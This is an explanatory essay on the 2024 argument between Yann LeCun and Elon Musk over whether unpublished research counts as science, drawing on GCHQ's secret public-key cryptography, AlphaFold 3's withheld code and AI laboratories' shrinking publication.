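# Yann LeCun, Elon Musk and the claim that unpublished research is not science

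## What LeCun and Musk said in May and June 2024

In late May 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the businessman Elon Musk argued on X, the social network Musk owns. The argument began with a job advertisement and turned into a dispute about what the word "science" means. LeCun wrote that unpublished research is not science, and Musk called this one of the dumbest things anyone had ever said. The question still matters because the companies that build the most capable AI systems now keep much of their research to themselves.

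LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and a professor at New York University. He is one of the pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, and holds the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. He has since left Meta, and the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had launched the AI company xAI in 2023. The two men were still at odds in 2026, when LeCun told CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure", according to The Next Web's *The 'godfather of AI' called xAI a failure*.

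Much of the argument depends on what "publish" means. In the wide sense, researchers publish when they make their work public in a form that others can check. In the narrow sense, they publish when a journal or conference accepts the work after peer review, in which other specialists look for errors and advise on whether to accept it. A preprint is a paper posted online before peer review, or without it, so it counts as published only in the wide sense. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder pointed out during the quarrel that people were confusing the two senses, according to *Does Science Require Publication?* (2024), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons.

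Research is reproducible if others can obtain the same result from what its authors disclosed. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (2019), a paper on Meta's research site, distinguishes two kinds of reproducibility in AI. Reproducing a method means running the same procedure again and getting the same numbers, while reproducing a finding means reaching the same conclusion. The paper treats reproducing findings as a fundamental step of scientific inquiry that easy reruns of code cannot replace. Both kinds require a good deal of disclosure. According to *Are Those Results Reproducible?*, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has asked authors for clear descriptions of their algorithms and models, the memory and data they used, the number of times they ran the model and a link to the source code. Theoretical papers must list their assumptions and include the complete proof.

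LeCun also campaigned for companies to give their AI models away. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer discloses the training data and code. Releasing weights is different from publishing research. People can run and modify a downloaded model without learning how the developer made it. A developer can also publish a paper that explains a method in full without releasing a model.

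### Publishing as a policy at Meta

LeCun had held his view of publication for years before he argued with Musk about it. He joined Facebook (now Meta) in December 2013 and founded its fundamental AI research laboratory, FAIR, where scientists published their work as a matter of policy and often released their code. The policy was partly meant to attract researchers. Tim Higgins of The Wall Street Journal, in an article reposted by EMEA Tribune (2024), writes that Meta and Google recruited the best AI researchers from universities by letting them keep releasing their research while they worked on products. Professors who stopped publishing would have lost standing among other academics, and few would have taken a job that required it.

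LeCun also thought that publishing made research better. On 27 December 2022 he posted a thread on how a laboratory benefits from telling its scientists they must publish. He explained one of these benefits in another post, on how to manage a research laboratory, which the blog New Savanna reprinted in June 2024 in *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation*. Managers have to be good at spotting worthless work, he wrote, "not necessarily because scientists are dishonest, but often because they are self-deluded." People inside a laboratory can easily believe they have invented something wonderful. If they publish the work and release the code, outsiders will help to sort the good results from the rest. By this reasoning, the employer learns which of its projects are sound, so it gains from publication even if it cares nothing for the progress of science at large.

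In posts from about November 2023 (preserved in a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face), LeCun also wrote that science "is not a zero-sum game", that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas, and that research speeds up when scientists communicate more and faster. In the same period, he called the idea that some knowledge is too dangerous for people to have "obscurantism". He also pointed readers to FAIR's public code, including tools for searching large datasets and picking out objects in images.

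### The exchange of 27 May

In a post, Musk invited people to join xAI if they "believe in our mission of understanding the universe", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta's AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024). He added that the mission "requires maximally rigorous pursuit of the truth, without regard to popularity or political correctness." xAI had just raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion and was competing with Meta for a small pool of specialists.

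LeCun answered by parodying the advertisement. His version began "Join xAI if you can stand a boss who" and listed three complaints about Musk. The first was that Musk says the problem his employees are working on will be solved next year. The second was that he also says their work will kill everyone and must be stopped or paused, which LeCun joked would mean six months of vacation. The third was that he claims to be devoted to the truth but "spews crazy-ass conspiracy theories" on the network he owns.

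Reports disagree about the date of LeCun's reply. VentureBeat gives Sunday 26 May, but the post itself, embedded by Gizmodo (2024), is dated Monday 27 May and is the better evidence. Higgins also puts the start of the exchange on that Monday, which was Memorial Day in the United States.

LeCun then told another user that he was a scientist, "not a business or product person". Musk said that LeCun was "just following orders". LeCun replied, "You don't seem to understand how research works," and Musk asked, "What 'science' have you done in the past 5 years?" LeCun answered, "Over 80 technical papers published since January 2022. What about you?" and linked to his profile on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic writing, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk just spent a chunk of his Memorial Day weekend* (2024). Musk replied, "That's nothing, you're going soft. Try harder!"

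Neither man seems to have taken this part very seriously. LeCun told one onlooker that he had been stuck on an eight-hour transatlantic flight with free wifi and had found it all "pretty entertaining". But his answer about the 80 papers anticipates the later claim, since Musk asked about science and LeCun replied with a count of publications. The answer was odd because, in his post on managing a laboratory, LeCun advises against judging researchers by simple measures such as the number of publications. Eighty papers in 29 months is nearly three a month, a rate that reflects the size of the group around LeCun more than the worth of any one result. Marcus, in *Elon Musk 1, Yann LeCun 1*, noted that Musk missed the chance to ask whether any of the papers mattered.

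### Convolutional networks in Tesla's cars

The argument then turned to convolutional neural networks, or ConvNets, which LeCun could cite as research that had led to a product. In 1989, as a researcher at Bell Labs, he had co-written a paper that introduced them. For decades they were the standard way for computers to recognise what is in an image.

A ConvNet slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight in the filter by the pixel underneath and adds up the products:

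output(i, j) = Σ filter(m, n) × image(i + m, j + n), summed over all positions m, n in the filter.

The output is high wherever the image contains the pattern that the filter has learned to detect, such as a vertical edge. Further layers apply new filters to the results of earlier ones, combining edges into shapes and shapes into objects such as cars or traffic cones. Each filter uses the same few weights across the whole image, so it can detect its pattern anywhere. A three-by-three filter has nine weights for each channel of the image. Tesla's engineers have described camera images of 1280 by 960 pixels, or about 1.2 million pixels. A unit connected to every pixel would need 1.2 million weights, and a network of such units would have to learn separately what a pedestrian looks like in each part of the frame.

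LeCun posted that "every single driving assistance system today uses ConvNets." Musk replied that Tesla no longer used them much. LeCun said he was curious "how you could possibly do real-time camera image understanding" without ConvNets in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software.

Tesla's disclosures support LeCun on the history. At an event in 2021, the company's engineers described a vision system that passed each camera's image through a RegNet. DeepDataMiningLearning's course notes, *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage*, classify RegNet as a convolutional design from 2020 and trace other parts of the system to published papers. Researchers at LeCun's own laboratory devised and published RegNet. Musk, however, was talking about 2024, three years and several software versions later, so this does not refute him. By then engineers could do much of the same work with transformers,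 an architecture that relates all parts of an input to one another instead of sliding filters over it.

LeCun was using ConvNets as an example of how products come about, so his argument did not depend on who was right about the current software. "Technological marvels don't just pop out of the vacuum," he wrote; they rest on years or decades of published research. If scientists stopped sharing their findings, he added, progress in technology "would slow to a crawl." If Tesla had replaced its ConvNets with transformers, it was still using a published invention, which researchers at Google had introduced in a 2017 paper. LeCun has kept returning to the example. In the interview with Manyika, he says he is proud that driver-assistance systems became mandatory in Europe and cut frontal collisions by 40 percent.

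This is a good argument that companies depend on published research, but it does not establish a definition of science. Tesla could have built on public papers and then done equally careful research that it never released. The history of ConvNets does not settle whether that research would count as science.

### Three versions of the claim

The next day, Tuesday 28 May, LeCun replied to another user, "Well, if it's not published, it's definitely not science." Musk answered, "This is one of the dumbest things anyone has ever said," according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Mocks Meta AI Chief*.

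LeCun defended himself the same day in a much longer post, arguing that research counts as science only if it is correct, reproducible and published in enough detail. Benzinga reports that he stressed peer review and warned that without these things the methods might be flawed and the work would stay unknown and unused. Nature covered the quarrel in a news story headed "What is science?", and McGarty (2024), in *Does Science Demand Publication?*, quotes Nature's summary of LeCun's position, which is that research becomes science only when it forms a body of knowledge that has been tested for correctness and reproducibility and then published. LeCun ended the post by telling researchers who don't publish that "No one will ever hear about your work" and "You'll die bitter and forgotten." He made an exception for someone who turned unpublished research into a product, who "might die rich", though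 still "a bit bitter and largely forgotten."

The post drew much criticism, some of it for its tone. Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, complained of "extreme arrogance and elitism". In a later post, which Higgins quotes, LeCun clarified that he meant science advances when ideas collide and people verify, analyse, reproduce and improve them.

| | One-line reply | Long post | Clarification |
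|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "if it's not published, it's definitely not science" | "If you do research and don't publish, it's not Science" | Without publication "in some way", research "will likely have no impact" |
| What the researcher loses by not publishing | The name of science | The name of science, outside checks, users and a lasting reputation | Influence on other people's work |
| What counts as publishing | LeCun does not define it | A detailed account, with an emphasis on peer review | Any route |
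| Strength | No exceptions | No exceptions on science; one for wealth | A probability |

LeCun makes the same claim about the word "science" in his one-line reply and his long post, but in the post he adds three reasons. The first concerns truth, because a scientist who works unobserved can make a mistake and never find out. LeCun had told managers the same thing about self-deluded researchers. The second concerns use, because nobody can build on a result they have never heard of. The third concerns fame, which has no bearing on whether the work was scientific, since a researcher can do excellent science and die forgotten.

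Nature's summary puts the tests before publication, but outsiders can hardly try to reproduce a result until its authors have disclosed how they got it. The claim is more persuasive if publication comes first and makes outside testing possible, which is how LeCun had described it in his advice on running a laboratory.

LeCun's clarification was a different and much more modest claim than his one-line reply. "In some way" lets in preprints, and perhaps technical reports and released code, so he was no longer stressing peer review. "Likely" makes the claim a prediction instead of a rule. Most importantly, he now said that unpublished research would fail to have an effect, whereas before he had said that it was not science. One example of good secret science would disprove the original reply but not the clarification, which would hold even if a few secret projects had large effects, provided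 that most secret research came to nothing. LeCun presented the clarification as what he had meant all along, but someone could accept it while agreeing with Musk about the original. Musk did not address the difference. His final response was a picture of Pepé Le Pew, the French skunk from the Looney Tunes cartoons, with the caption "my honest reaction".

### The posts on secrecy

On Sunday 2 June LeCun set out his opinion of Musk at length. He began by praising Musk's cars, rockets, solar energy systems and satellites, and added, "I also like his positions on open source and patents" (quoted in Entireweb's *Elon Musk Is Feuding With Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun*, 2024). Musk had announced in 2014 that Tesla would open its patents to everyone (Physics Today, *Elon Musk acts to promote open source electric car development*, 2014), and in March 2024 xAI had made the model behind its chatbot, Grok,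 publicly available.

LeCun objected to the way Musk treated scientists. "Secrecy hampers progress and discourages talents from joining the effort," he wrote, as quoted in *Meta's AI Chief Is in the Middle of a Public Clash* (Shibu, 2024). A paraphrase in Global Village Space's *Yann LeCun Criticizes Elon Musk's Treatment of Scientists* adds a qualification missing from the posts of 28 May: technology and product development may get by without openness and publications, but forward-looking research cannot. This makes the dispute narrower than it had looked, because LeCun does not object to an engineer improving Tesla's software in private, as long as nobody calls it research. The distinction also explains how he could praise Musk for openness and accuse him of secrecy in the same post, since a company can give away its patents or a finished model and still forbid its scientists to write papers.

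Musk replied that day with another meme. LeCun searched for Musk's publications and found a single technical paper on Google Scholar, from 2019, about the brain implants of Musk's company Neuralink. According to Newsio's *Meta AI chief LeCun slams Elon Musk over 'blatantly false' predictions* (2024), the paper lists Musk as lead author and "Neuralink" as second author, in place of the scientists' names. LeCun said he was sure the scientists were "super happy about that", and hoped they would not "die bitter and forgotten". On Monday 3 June, Musk wrote that LeCun had been "out of touch with AI for a long time".

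## Whether unpublished research can be science

LeCun's critics were answering three different claims. Some took him to mean that publication is necessary for science, so secret research never counts, however good it is. Some took him to mean that publication is sufficient, so anything in a journal counts. Others disputed his prediction that unpublished research will have no effect. These claims are independent, because a brilliant result can stay secret and influence nobody, and a secret weapon can change history whether or not people call the research behind it science.

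LeCun claimed that research must be published to be science and that unpublished work goes unnoticed, but he never said that publication is enough. In the long post he also required research to be correct and reproducible, which excludes much of what journals print. But some readers understandably thought he considered publication enough, given his boast about 80 papers.

### The replies of 2024

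The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the one-line reply "a ridiculous claim", because companies do a lot of science internally. He thought LeCun had confused "the common currency of science (publication) with the thing (discovery) itself." Papers earn scientists jobs and reputations, but they only report discoveries already made. Marcus's objection is persuasive if science consists of discoveries. LeCun was thinking of science as a process in which people test each other's work, and on that view a discovery that no outsider has examined is still unconfirmed.

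Marcus added that much published work is poor science, which he called a refutation of the "contrapositive" of LeCun's claim. He had refuted the converse, "if it's published, it's science", which LeCun had not asserted. LeCun's claim was "if it's not published, it's not science", and its contrapositive, "if it's science, it's published", is equivalent to it.

Other critics made the same mistake. McGarty cited a study that found the retraction rate for European biomedical papers quadrupled between 2000 and 2021, and that misconduct accounted for two-thirds of the retractions. That is a good reason not to trust a paper just because a journal accepted it. It also slightly supports LeCun's claim, since outsiders can only expose a bad paper if they can read it. In Mind Matters' *Musk and LeCun Have a Superficial Debate About Science*, Jeffrey Funk recalled that Nature rejected a 2005 paper by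 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman within 24 hours, and that Science and Cell rejected it too. The research later won them a Nobel Prize.

Karikó's case counts against LeCun only if "publish" is used in its narrow sense. According to 4gravitons, Hossenfelder argues that scientists usually need journals in practice but not in principle, whereas making the work public is "100% necessary". She therefore rejected LeCun's stress on peer review but accepted the rest of his claim.

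Whether Palmer Luckey's charge of elitism is fair also depends on what LeCun meant by publication. Editors and reviewers decide who gets into a journal, so a definition based on journals would let an established profession decide who counts as a scientist, but almost anyone can post a preprint. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, took LeCun's side. The Wall Street Journal quotes him as calling scientists who publish openly "the cornerstone of technological progress", although they get less money and recognition than entrepreneurs. Delangue has an interest in the matter, because his company depends on people sharing their models. He was arguing that open publication is valuable, and Musk could have agreed with that and still thought LeCun's definition was dumb.

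### Alchemy and the Manhattan Project

The physicist who writes 4gravitons says philosophers of science define science in order to explain why people learned so much about nature in a few centuries, and he thinks publication has to be part of the explanation. Alchemists studied many of the same things as later chemists and had some valuable insights. But they feared what their knowledge might lead to and wrote almost entirely in code, so their insights never built on each other. Knowledge began to accumulate when natural philosophers started writing to each other as clearly as they could.

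Some people on X objected that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was secret but surely science. The physicist replied, "I'm willing to bite this bullet." He did not think it was science, because the Soviets mostly had to start from scratch, apart from some smuggled secrets. That understates how much the smuggled secrets helped, since the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow. And if the Soviets did have to repeat much of the work, secrecy slowed them down, but that does not show that the physicists at Los Alamos weren't doing science.

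He then partly withdrew this answer. The project's scientists wrote internal reports and "did publish to each other", so perhaps people can do science within a closed community, only more slowly. This concession turns a yes-or-no question about publication into one about how many people can read and criticise the work.

In the comments, a reader named Andrew Oh-Willeke argued that work held back until an agreed date, as many research teams' results are, is already science before anyone announces it, so publication can't be what makes it science. Physicists measuring the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, kept their data encrypted until the last moment so that they could not bias the result. Charles Darwin, whom McGarty also mentions, is an extreme case. He worked out natural selection in 1838 but did not publish it until 1858, so if science requires publication, his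 notebooks were not science for twenty years.

The physicist replied that delays matter little unless they last lifetimes. More importantly, he said, the word "science" describes what a community does systematically, so it makes little sense to apply it to one person's act. Military research and some corporate research troubled him because people end up having to discover the same things more than once.

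### Public-key cryptography

In the 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, secretly discovered public-key cryptography, one of the most useful ideas in computing. American academics discovered it again a few years later.

Before then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalls that managing these keys was "a headache for the armed forces" and that everyone, including him, assumed it was unavoidable. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone about protecting phone calls. In the method it described, the recipient adds noise to the line to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper, then subtracts the noise, which only he knows. He and the speaker need no shared secret because he takes part in the encryption. In bed one night, Ellis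 realised that ordinary messages could, in principle, also be encrypted without a shared secret.

His proof uses three tables, which even an eavesdropper may have. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender. The sender looks up x together with the message p in the second table and sends back the result, z. The recipient then looks up z together with k in the third table and finds p. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper can't work back from x to k, and can't find p without k.

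Ellis considered himself weak in number theory and left others to find a practical method. Clifford Cocks had one by November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends their product, N. The sender encrypts a message M, written as a number smaller than N, by calculating

C = M^N (mod N),

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. The recipient knows P and Q, so he can find numbers P′ and Q′ for which

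P × P′ = 1 (mod Q − 1) and Q × Q′ = 1 (mod P − 1).

He then recovers the message from

M = C^P′ (mod Q) and M = C^Q′ (mod P).

If the primes are 5 and 7, N is 35. A message of 2 is sent as 18, the remainder when 2^35 is divided by 35. Here P′ is 5 and Q′ is 3. The recipient recovers the message because 18^5 divided by 7 and 18^3 divided by 5 both leave a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper would have to split N into its primes. That is easy for 35, but nobody is known to be able to do it with an ordinary computer when each prime is hundreds of digits long.

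In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published almost the same method, now known by their initials as RSA. They let the recipient choose the power to which the sender raises the message, where Cocks had always used N. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had already published the general idea, as well as a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Ellis gives the dates of the reports and papers:

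| Idea | Secret GCHQ report | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| A method using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| A method based on the "knapsack" problem | None | Ralph Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

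GCHQ acknowledged its discoveries in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

LeCun's one-line reply implies that Cocks was not doing science in 1973, but that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were in 1977, with nearly the same equations. It is hard to say what Cocks lacked. Ellis calls cryptography "a most unusual science" and explains that its practitioners work in closed communities so that they can check one another's work without informing their adversaries. The group did check ideas this way, and found flaws in several for a practical method before Cocks produced his. Ellis even writes that he "published" his proof in 1970, meaning in a secret report.

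LeCun's long post, which gave reasons for his claim, fits the case a little better. Cocks's method was correct and other mathematicians could follow it, so the danger that researchers will fool themselves was smaller than LeCun suggested, at least in a group with capable colleagues. But his warning that nobody would use the work was largely right. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance. An army distributes keys down a chain of command, and its soldiers rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers. GCHQ's mathematicians therefore did not think of digital signatures, which let someone prove to a stranger that a message is theirs. Schneier goes too far when he says they did not see their idea as a solution to the problem of managing keys, since Ellis says he started from that problem. Still,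 the first military device to use the technique appeared only in the 1980s, long after academics had developed it in public.

This is good evidence for LeCun's clarification. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits the public work with creating a new field of inquiry, and notes that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of GCHQ's work. The evidence gives less support to LeCun's remark about dying "bitter and forgotten". Ellis's memoir is generous, and he makes a point of crediting Williamson with a method that people often attributed to Ellis. In 2021 the US National Security Agency inducted Ellis, Williamson and Cocks into its Hall of Honor, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*.

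### AlphaFold 3

Researchers can also publish in a leading journal without giving outsiders the means to check their work. On 8 May 2024, less than three weeks before LeCun and Musk began arguing, Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3. This AI system, built by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind had released the code of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, but it offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules.

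According to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it. He joined Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues in an open letter to the journal, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They complained that outsiders could not try the system on new drug-like molecules, although its ability to handle them was one of the paper's central claims. They wrote that so little disclosure would suit "an announcement on a company website". More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University called the paper "an advertisement and at best a white paper."

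Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts limits on sharing code, and mentioned biosecurity as one possible reason. This was not a convincing defence of the AlphaFold 3 decision, because John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, had reportedly told the press that the companies consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the small added risk. The journal argued more convincingly in an editorial that private organisations fund most of the world's research and do not publish it in peer-reviewed journals, so editors should work with companies that are willing to submit some of theirs. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University objected that this was a double standard, since Nature expects academics to provide their code, and that it could lower standards across the field.

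The paper did come with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a programmer can turn into a working program. Outsiders could not rerun DeepMind's system, but they could try to reach the same findings by building their own, as AlQuraishi's group set out to do. Wankowicz and colleagues expected this to take months and doubted that anyone could fully validate the result. DeepMind also never released the code for AlphaZero, its earlier chess program. One commenter at Retraction Watch complained that volunteers who rebuilt it from the paper got a weaker player. Another answered that the volunteers' program, Leela Chess Zero, had since overtaken the original.

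After the letter appeared, DeepMind promised to release the model within six months, and did so in November 2024. Anyone could then download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights, on request, according to a Nature report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*.

So AlphaFold 3 was published in the narrow sense six months before outsiders could test it properly. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, argues that the AlphaFold 3 paper should have stayed a preprint until everything needed to reproduce it was available. That puts reproducibility ahead of peer review, as LeCun's reasons would suggest. But Stephanie Wankowicz, who led the protest, distinguished a discovery from its adequate publication, as Marcus did. She told Genetic Engineering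 & Biotechnology News that scientists wanted access because "this is probably really good science".

### Sharing as the mark of science

LeCun's definition has a more careful counterpart. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists expect one another to follow. One, which he called "communism", requires scientists to make their work freely available, claim no ownership of it and leave it open to the judgement of other scientists. The others require them to judge ideas without regard to who proposed them, put evidence before their own interests, and test every claim systematically.

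Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, use the norm of sharing as a test of what counts as science. They reject the idea that "scientific" means "reliable". Scientists are often wrong, and physicists who believed Newton's theory were still doing science, while people reliably know the colour of the furniture in front of them without doing any. The word is also useless as criticism if it only means "good", because the people being criticised already think their work is good. Bright and Heesen therefore look for a social rule that scientists in most fields accept but that does not guarantee truth, and they find it in sharing. In the surveys they cite, more than three-quarters of scientists endorse each of Merton's norms, and support for sharing reaches 95 percent.

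On their account, a claim is scientific if its authors make it available to other scientists and do not use property rights to stop them from examining or using it. They treat this as a matter of degree. The test excludes alchemists, who kept their findings secret. It also excludes cranks, who publish eagerly but ignore criticism, so publication alone is not enough. Unlike the standard in LeCun's long post, the test does not require research to be correct. Taken literally, his standard would disqualify every honest scientist who turned out to be wrong.

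Bright and Heesen care most about commercial research, especially in the drug industry. Companies can hide unwelcome results and design studies to produce the answers they want, and tobacco firms spread doubt about findings they knew to be sound. Bright and Heesen argue that if people call this work "science", it benefits from a reputation that others earned by exposing their work to criticism. By their standard, a company's research becomes more scientific as the company shares more of it, so the papers that LeCun's laboratory at Meta released would qualify, and AlphaFold 3 became more scientific in November 2024.

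They say that they chose the test largely because it lets them criticise commercial research, and they offer it as a plausible candidate, without a conclusive argument for it. They also consider the objection that companies forced to share their findings would do less research, and reply that governments could nationalise the companies, which would change their incentives. But public ownership does not guarantee openness, since GCHQ belonged to the British state and kept its discovery secret for more than two decades.

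Their evidence also fits some kinds of secret research better than others, because secrecy is most dangerous when the people keeping the secret benefit from a particular answer. A drug company profits if a study makes its product look safe, whether or not the product is safe. GCHQ had nothing to gain from a cipher that only looked secure, so it had a strong reason to find its own mistakes.

Bright and Heesen also concede that sharing work does not make it more likely to be true, so keeping it secret does not make it false. Much of the anger at LeCun came from people who heard "not science" as "not good". On Bright and Heesen's account, it means only that the researchers have not taken part in a common enterprise, which is a much milder claim about Cocks and an accurate one.

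LeCun's claim therefore holds for research communities, but not as a rule about single results. A field whose members routinely hide their results loses much of what has made science successful, because others cannot correct their errors or build on what they find, and someone has to make each discovery again. But a small group can do rigorous work in secret if its members check one another. LeCun's weaker claim about impact is also plausible, although the Manhattan Project is a major exception. That claim is hard to test, because historians know about GCHQ's discovery only because the agency eventually chose to reveal it, and nobody can count the secret results that had no effect or those that changed a product or a weapon without outsiders learning why.

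## How AI laboratories cut back on publishing, and why LeCun left Meta

When LeCun and Musk quarrelled in 2024, some leading AI companies had already stopped explaining how they built their best models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 gives the model's test scores and discusses its risks at length, but omits its size and architecture, its training data and method, and the hardware and computing power used. Without these details, outsiders could test GPT-4 by using it but could not reproduce it. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding them. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so freely in earlier years.

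Google DeepMind kept publishing, but more selectively. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it harder to release papers (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Managers could hold back work for six months if they considered it strategic, and they refused to release some papers at all (ITdaily, *Gemini Above All*). The motive was commercial, as OpenAI had built its GPT models on the transformer, a Google invention. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now" (Xataka On, *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*).

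DeepMind's choice of what to hold back is more worrying than a six-month delay, which does science little lasting harm. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the scientists said DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed badly, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. People who read only the published papers will think too highly of Google's models, and they can't correct for results they have never seen. Bright and Heesen made the same complaint about drug companies.

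Google was also slow to document its products. At an international summit in 2024, it promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. But according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025), it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model, and published a six-page one three weeks later.

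Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on such disclosures. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies, covering how it built its main model, what the model can do and what risks it poses, and how people use it after release. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31. The averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had added new indicators and were scoring some companies, including xAI, for the first time. The index also does not measure what LeCun was asking for, since a company can document a product thoroughly without publishing any of the research behind it.

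### Researchers and engineers at xAI

At the end of July 2025, Musk announced that xAI would drop the job title "researcher" and call all its technical staff engineers. He described "researcher" as "a relic term from academia" and said that having both titles created a two-tier system. LeCun answered that research and engineering differ in how they operate, their methods, their openness and how they are evaluated, and that a company that judges both by the same criteria risks killing breakthroughs.

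His argument is mostly about how to evaluate researchers. An employer can judge engineers by whether the product works, but a researcher's idea may take decades to reach a product, if it ever does. The employer therefore has to rely on other specialists, who can judge the work only if they can read it. LeCun explains this more fully in his 2026 conversation with James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, in the journal Daedalus. He says managers should pay attention when a paper wins an award at a leading conference, when a preprint collects two hundred citations in a few months, or when the rest of the industry uses a software package that the company's own product teams ignored. He adds that scientists need some reward before the product arrives, and that they follow better methods if they know their work has to survive peer review.

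Musk offered SpaceX as a counterexample, saying it did more meaningful research on rockets and satellites than all the world's university laboratories combined, without calling anyone a researcher. This is a good reply to the claim that only publication can show whether research has succeeded, because anyone can see whether a rocket booster lands. But this test works because SpaceX turns its ideas into hardware within a few years. A manager can't use it to recognise a good idea that is twenty years from a product, and LeCun was worried about ideas of that kind.

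### Llama 4 and the changes at Meta

By then LeCun's position at Meta was weakening, partly because of Llama 4, a model he had not built. A product group separate from FAIR released it in April 2025 with impressive benchmark scores. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers.

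Outsiders had discovered part of this within days. A Llama 4 model called Maverick came second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. This was an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement mentioned, and not the version people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

This only partly supports LeCun's view of publication as a safeguard. Outsiders could make the comparison only because Meta had released the weights. But that openness did not stop the team from choosing flattering numbers for the launch announcement, which did not go through peer review as a conference paper would, even though the team knew that thousands of people would soon try the model.

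By LeCun's account, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the group. Zuckerberg then set up a new division to pursue superintelligence under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to whom LeCun had to report. In October 2025 The Information reported that papers from FAIR, which had always published as a matter of policy, now had to pass an additional internal review. The apparent aim was to keep useful ideas from competitors. The report did not list any papers that Meta had suppressed. LeCun was reportedly upset enough to tell colleagues that he might step down as chief scientist.

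### Why LeCun left

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company, and in interviews he mostly attributes this to his disagreement with Meta about language models. He told the RAISE conference in July 2026 that he had left to build "world models" and that large language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A world model predicts the state of the world after a given action, so a machine can use it to compare plans before acting. In the Financial Times interview, he complained that Meta's new recruits believed only in language models and that Wang had no research experience.

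The publication rules seem to have been a lesser reason for LeCun's departure than his disagreement with Meta over language models. The evidence that the rules nearly made him resign comes from anonymous colleagues, whereas he has argued publicly for years against relying on language models. Still, the two grievances are hard to separate, because Meta was racing to catch up with OpenAI and Google on language models, and a company in such a race has more to lose by publishing. If Meta had agreed with LeCun that the field still needed new ideas, it would have had a better reason to leave FAIR alone.

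His new company, AMI Labs, has promised to be more open. LeCun said in late 2025 that it would publish its basic research. When it raised about $1 billion in March 2026, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would release papers and much of its code. It has since released some papers and some code, but keeping the promise has required little sacrifice so far, because AMI is young and has little to protect.

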